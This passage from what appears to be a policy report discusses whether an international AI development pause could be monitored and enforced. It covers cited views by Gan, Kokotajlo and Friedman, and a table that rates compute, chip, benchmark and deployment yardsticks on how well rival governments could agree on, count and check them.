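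The plan also becomes harder to sustain over time, because growing stocks of chips leave each side less time to respond to cheating. In one example by Gan, the monitoring needed to deter cheating is worth its cost for only the first 19 months of a pause, or 32 months if monitoring costs half as much, while Plan A's pause lasts 60 months. Gan assumed the payoffs, so the finding that monitoring eventually stops being worth its cost is more reliable than the specific dates. Kokotajlo proposes destroying the data centres built since the deal if it collapses, which would return both countries to roughly where they started.

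In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that governments would accept such exposure. Radar can show that a missile is in the air, but experts would probably disagree about whether a piece of AI research was dangerous enough to justify destroying a rival's data centres. Friedman adds that the two sides would still have to trust the opening declarations, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors, and that by the plan's own assessment many of the necessary systems do not exist. *AI 2040* gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

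### Scores for each yardstick

The scores below are judgements about whether two rivals could agree on a definition, whether each could count its own total, and whether the other could check that total.

| Yardstick | Agreement | Counting | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | Fair: output is easy to define, but Taiwan's factories serve other countries | Good: a few companies keep production records | Good: factories are large, few and slow to build |
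| Chip stock | Fair: H100e is a precise unit, but memory speed and rented chips are in dispute | Fair: owners know their chips, but some have reason not to declare them | Fair: inspectors can count declared chips now but may miss smaller hidden sites |
| Researchers and data | Poor: neither skill nor data quality has an agreed unit | Poor: headcounts and token counts miss most of what matters | Poor: auditors cannot measure what people know |
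| Training compute | Fair: FLOP is clear, but experiments and distillation are not | Good: laboratories can calculate it from their own records | Poor: confirming a run needs deep access and methods still in research |
| Effective compute | Poor: estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.6 to 60 times a year | Poor: the factor changes with the task, scale and reference method | Poor: better algorithms leave almost no outside trace |
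| Benchmark results | Poor: the choice of tests can change the gap from 1 point to over 30 | Good: a laboratory can test its own models | Poor: a test cannot rule out a stronger, undeclared model |
| Lead time | Poor: the result depends on which models and dates count | Poor: neither side can calculate it without the other's results | Poor: either side may have a better model in private |
| Deployed AI | Poor: rivals would dispute which uses count | Fair: operators keep job records, but many companies hold them | Poor: auditors must see private work, and chips can change jobs within hours |
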